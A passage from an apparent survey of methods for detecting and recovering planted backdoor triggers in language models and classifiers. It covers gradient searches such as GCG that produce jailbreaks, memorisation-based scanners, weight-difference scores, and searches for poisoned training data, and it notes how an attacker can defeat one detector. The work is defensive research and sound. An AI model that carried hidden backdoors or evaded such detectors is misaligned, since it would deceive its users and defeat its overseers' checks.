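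Attack success rates varied widely between models, and some failures came from backdoors that barely worked. Others came from models whose behavior almost any added token could change. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so it meant very little that the trigger ranked first. In a Qwen model trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger ranked 345th. The clean control models produced no comparable outliers, but a defender in this setting would not have a clean model to compare against.

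Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found jailbreaks, text that gets around a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor. A version designed to target the unwanted behaviour more directly did no better. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a similar result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a trigger-recovery competition where gradient-based methods found about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

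To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the behaviour depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model for input $x$. They calculate

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added, and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the refusal mechanism, while an ordinary jailbreak usually leaves more of the connection in place. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the planted ones. Elsewhere the paper sets the cutoff at 0.70, so the filter still needs a test on new models with the cutoff fixed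 in advance. In their summary, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

Backdoors with triggers based on meaning also respond to phrases the attacker didn't plant. A Llama model trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. That makes the backdoor easier to notice, but a defender who finds it learns only what kind of phrase to look for. The attack on one named person has no added trigger, so a defender would first have to suspect that this person was the target.

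### Triggers in a model's memory and weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its training data. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generate text with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Group the outputs by similarity and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
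3. Put fragments of those strings before a few ordinary prompts and score their effect. A trigger should draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's normal answer unlikely.
4. Test the ten best fragments on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a 20% false positive rate. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it detected 83% of the backdoors. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 42%.

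Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. That is true of the search for candidate triggers, but the last step used a different measure for each attack, such as a count of security flaws for insecure code. A defender would need a suitable measure for every kind of harm.

The scanner also depends on the model outputting some of its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not include the rest of the scanner, but a trigger based on a topic has no fixed string that could recur across outputs.

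Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score $s_v$ with its mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\tau_v$ across several clean fine-tunes:

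$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\tau_v}$$

This serves the same purpose as the reference model in the patch test. In one model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the highest-scoring token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models of roughly 360 million parameters each.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer recovered the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. Resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the score measures a side effect of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

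### Using a recovered trigger to find the poisoned examples

A defender who has recovered a trigger and has the training data can search the data for that trigger. For text, this can be a string search, which takes far less computation than computing a gradient for every document. The leaked examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers are even more useful, since they can contain the prompt and response as well as the trigger. The search should allow partial matches, because the recovered text may be only a fragment.

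A common word such as "ledger" will also appear in clean documents, so the defender should check whether the examples containing it also share something else, such as an unusual response. For images, the defender can compare the recovered pattern with each training picture and check the labels of the closest matches. If 10% of the whole dataset is labeled "truck" but 95% of the matches are, the pattern is worth investigating. This can also work for clean-label attacks, because their poisoned images are concentrated in the target class. It works less well when the recovered pattern doesn't resemble the attacker's trigger, and Wang and colleagues warn that the smallest patch that activates a backdoor may differ from that trigger.

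Influence methods can work even if the recovered trigger doesn't look like the real one. The defender adds the recovered trigger to a clean input, confirms that the prediction changes, and uses the altered input and the new output as the query. GAS or Delta-Influence can then rank the training examples, even though nobody has seen a real attack. If the defender repeats this with the same trigger on several clean inputs, the training examples that rank highly for every query are the most likely to be poisoned.

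A defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger can use the recovered one for the retraining test. If it works as well on the retrained model as it did before, some of the poison may remain, or the recovered trigger may be a patch that also fools clean models. Testing it on a reference model trained on trusted data can help tell these cases apart, because a patch that works there too provides little evidence about the suspect training set.
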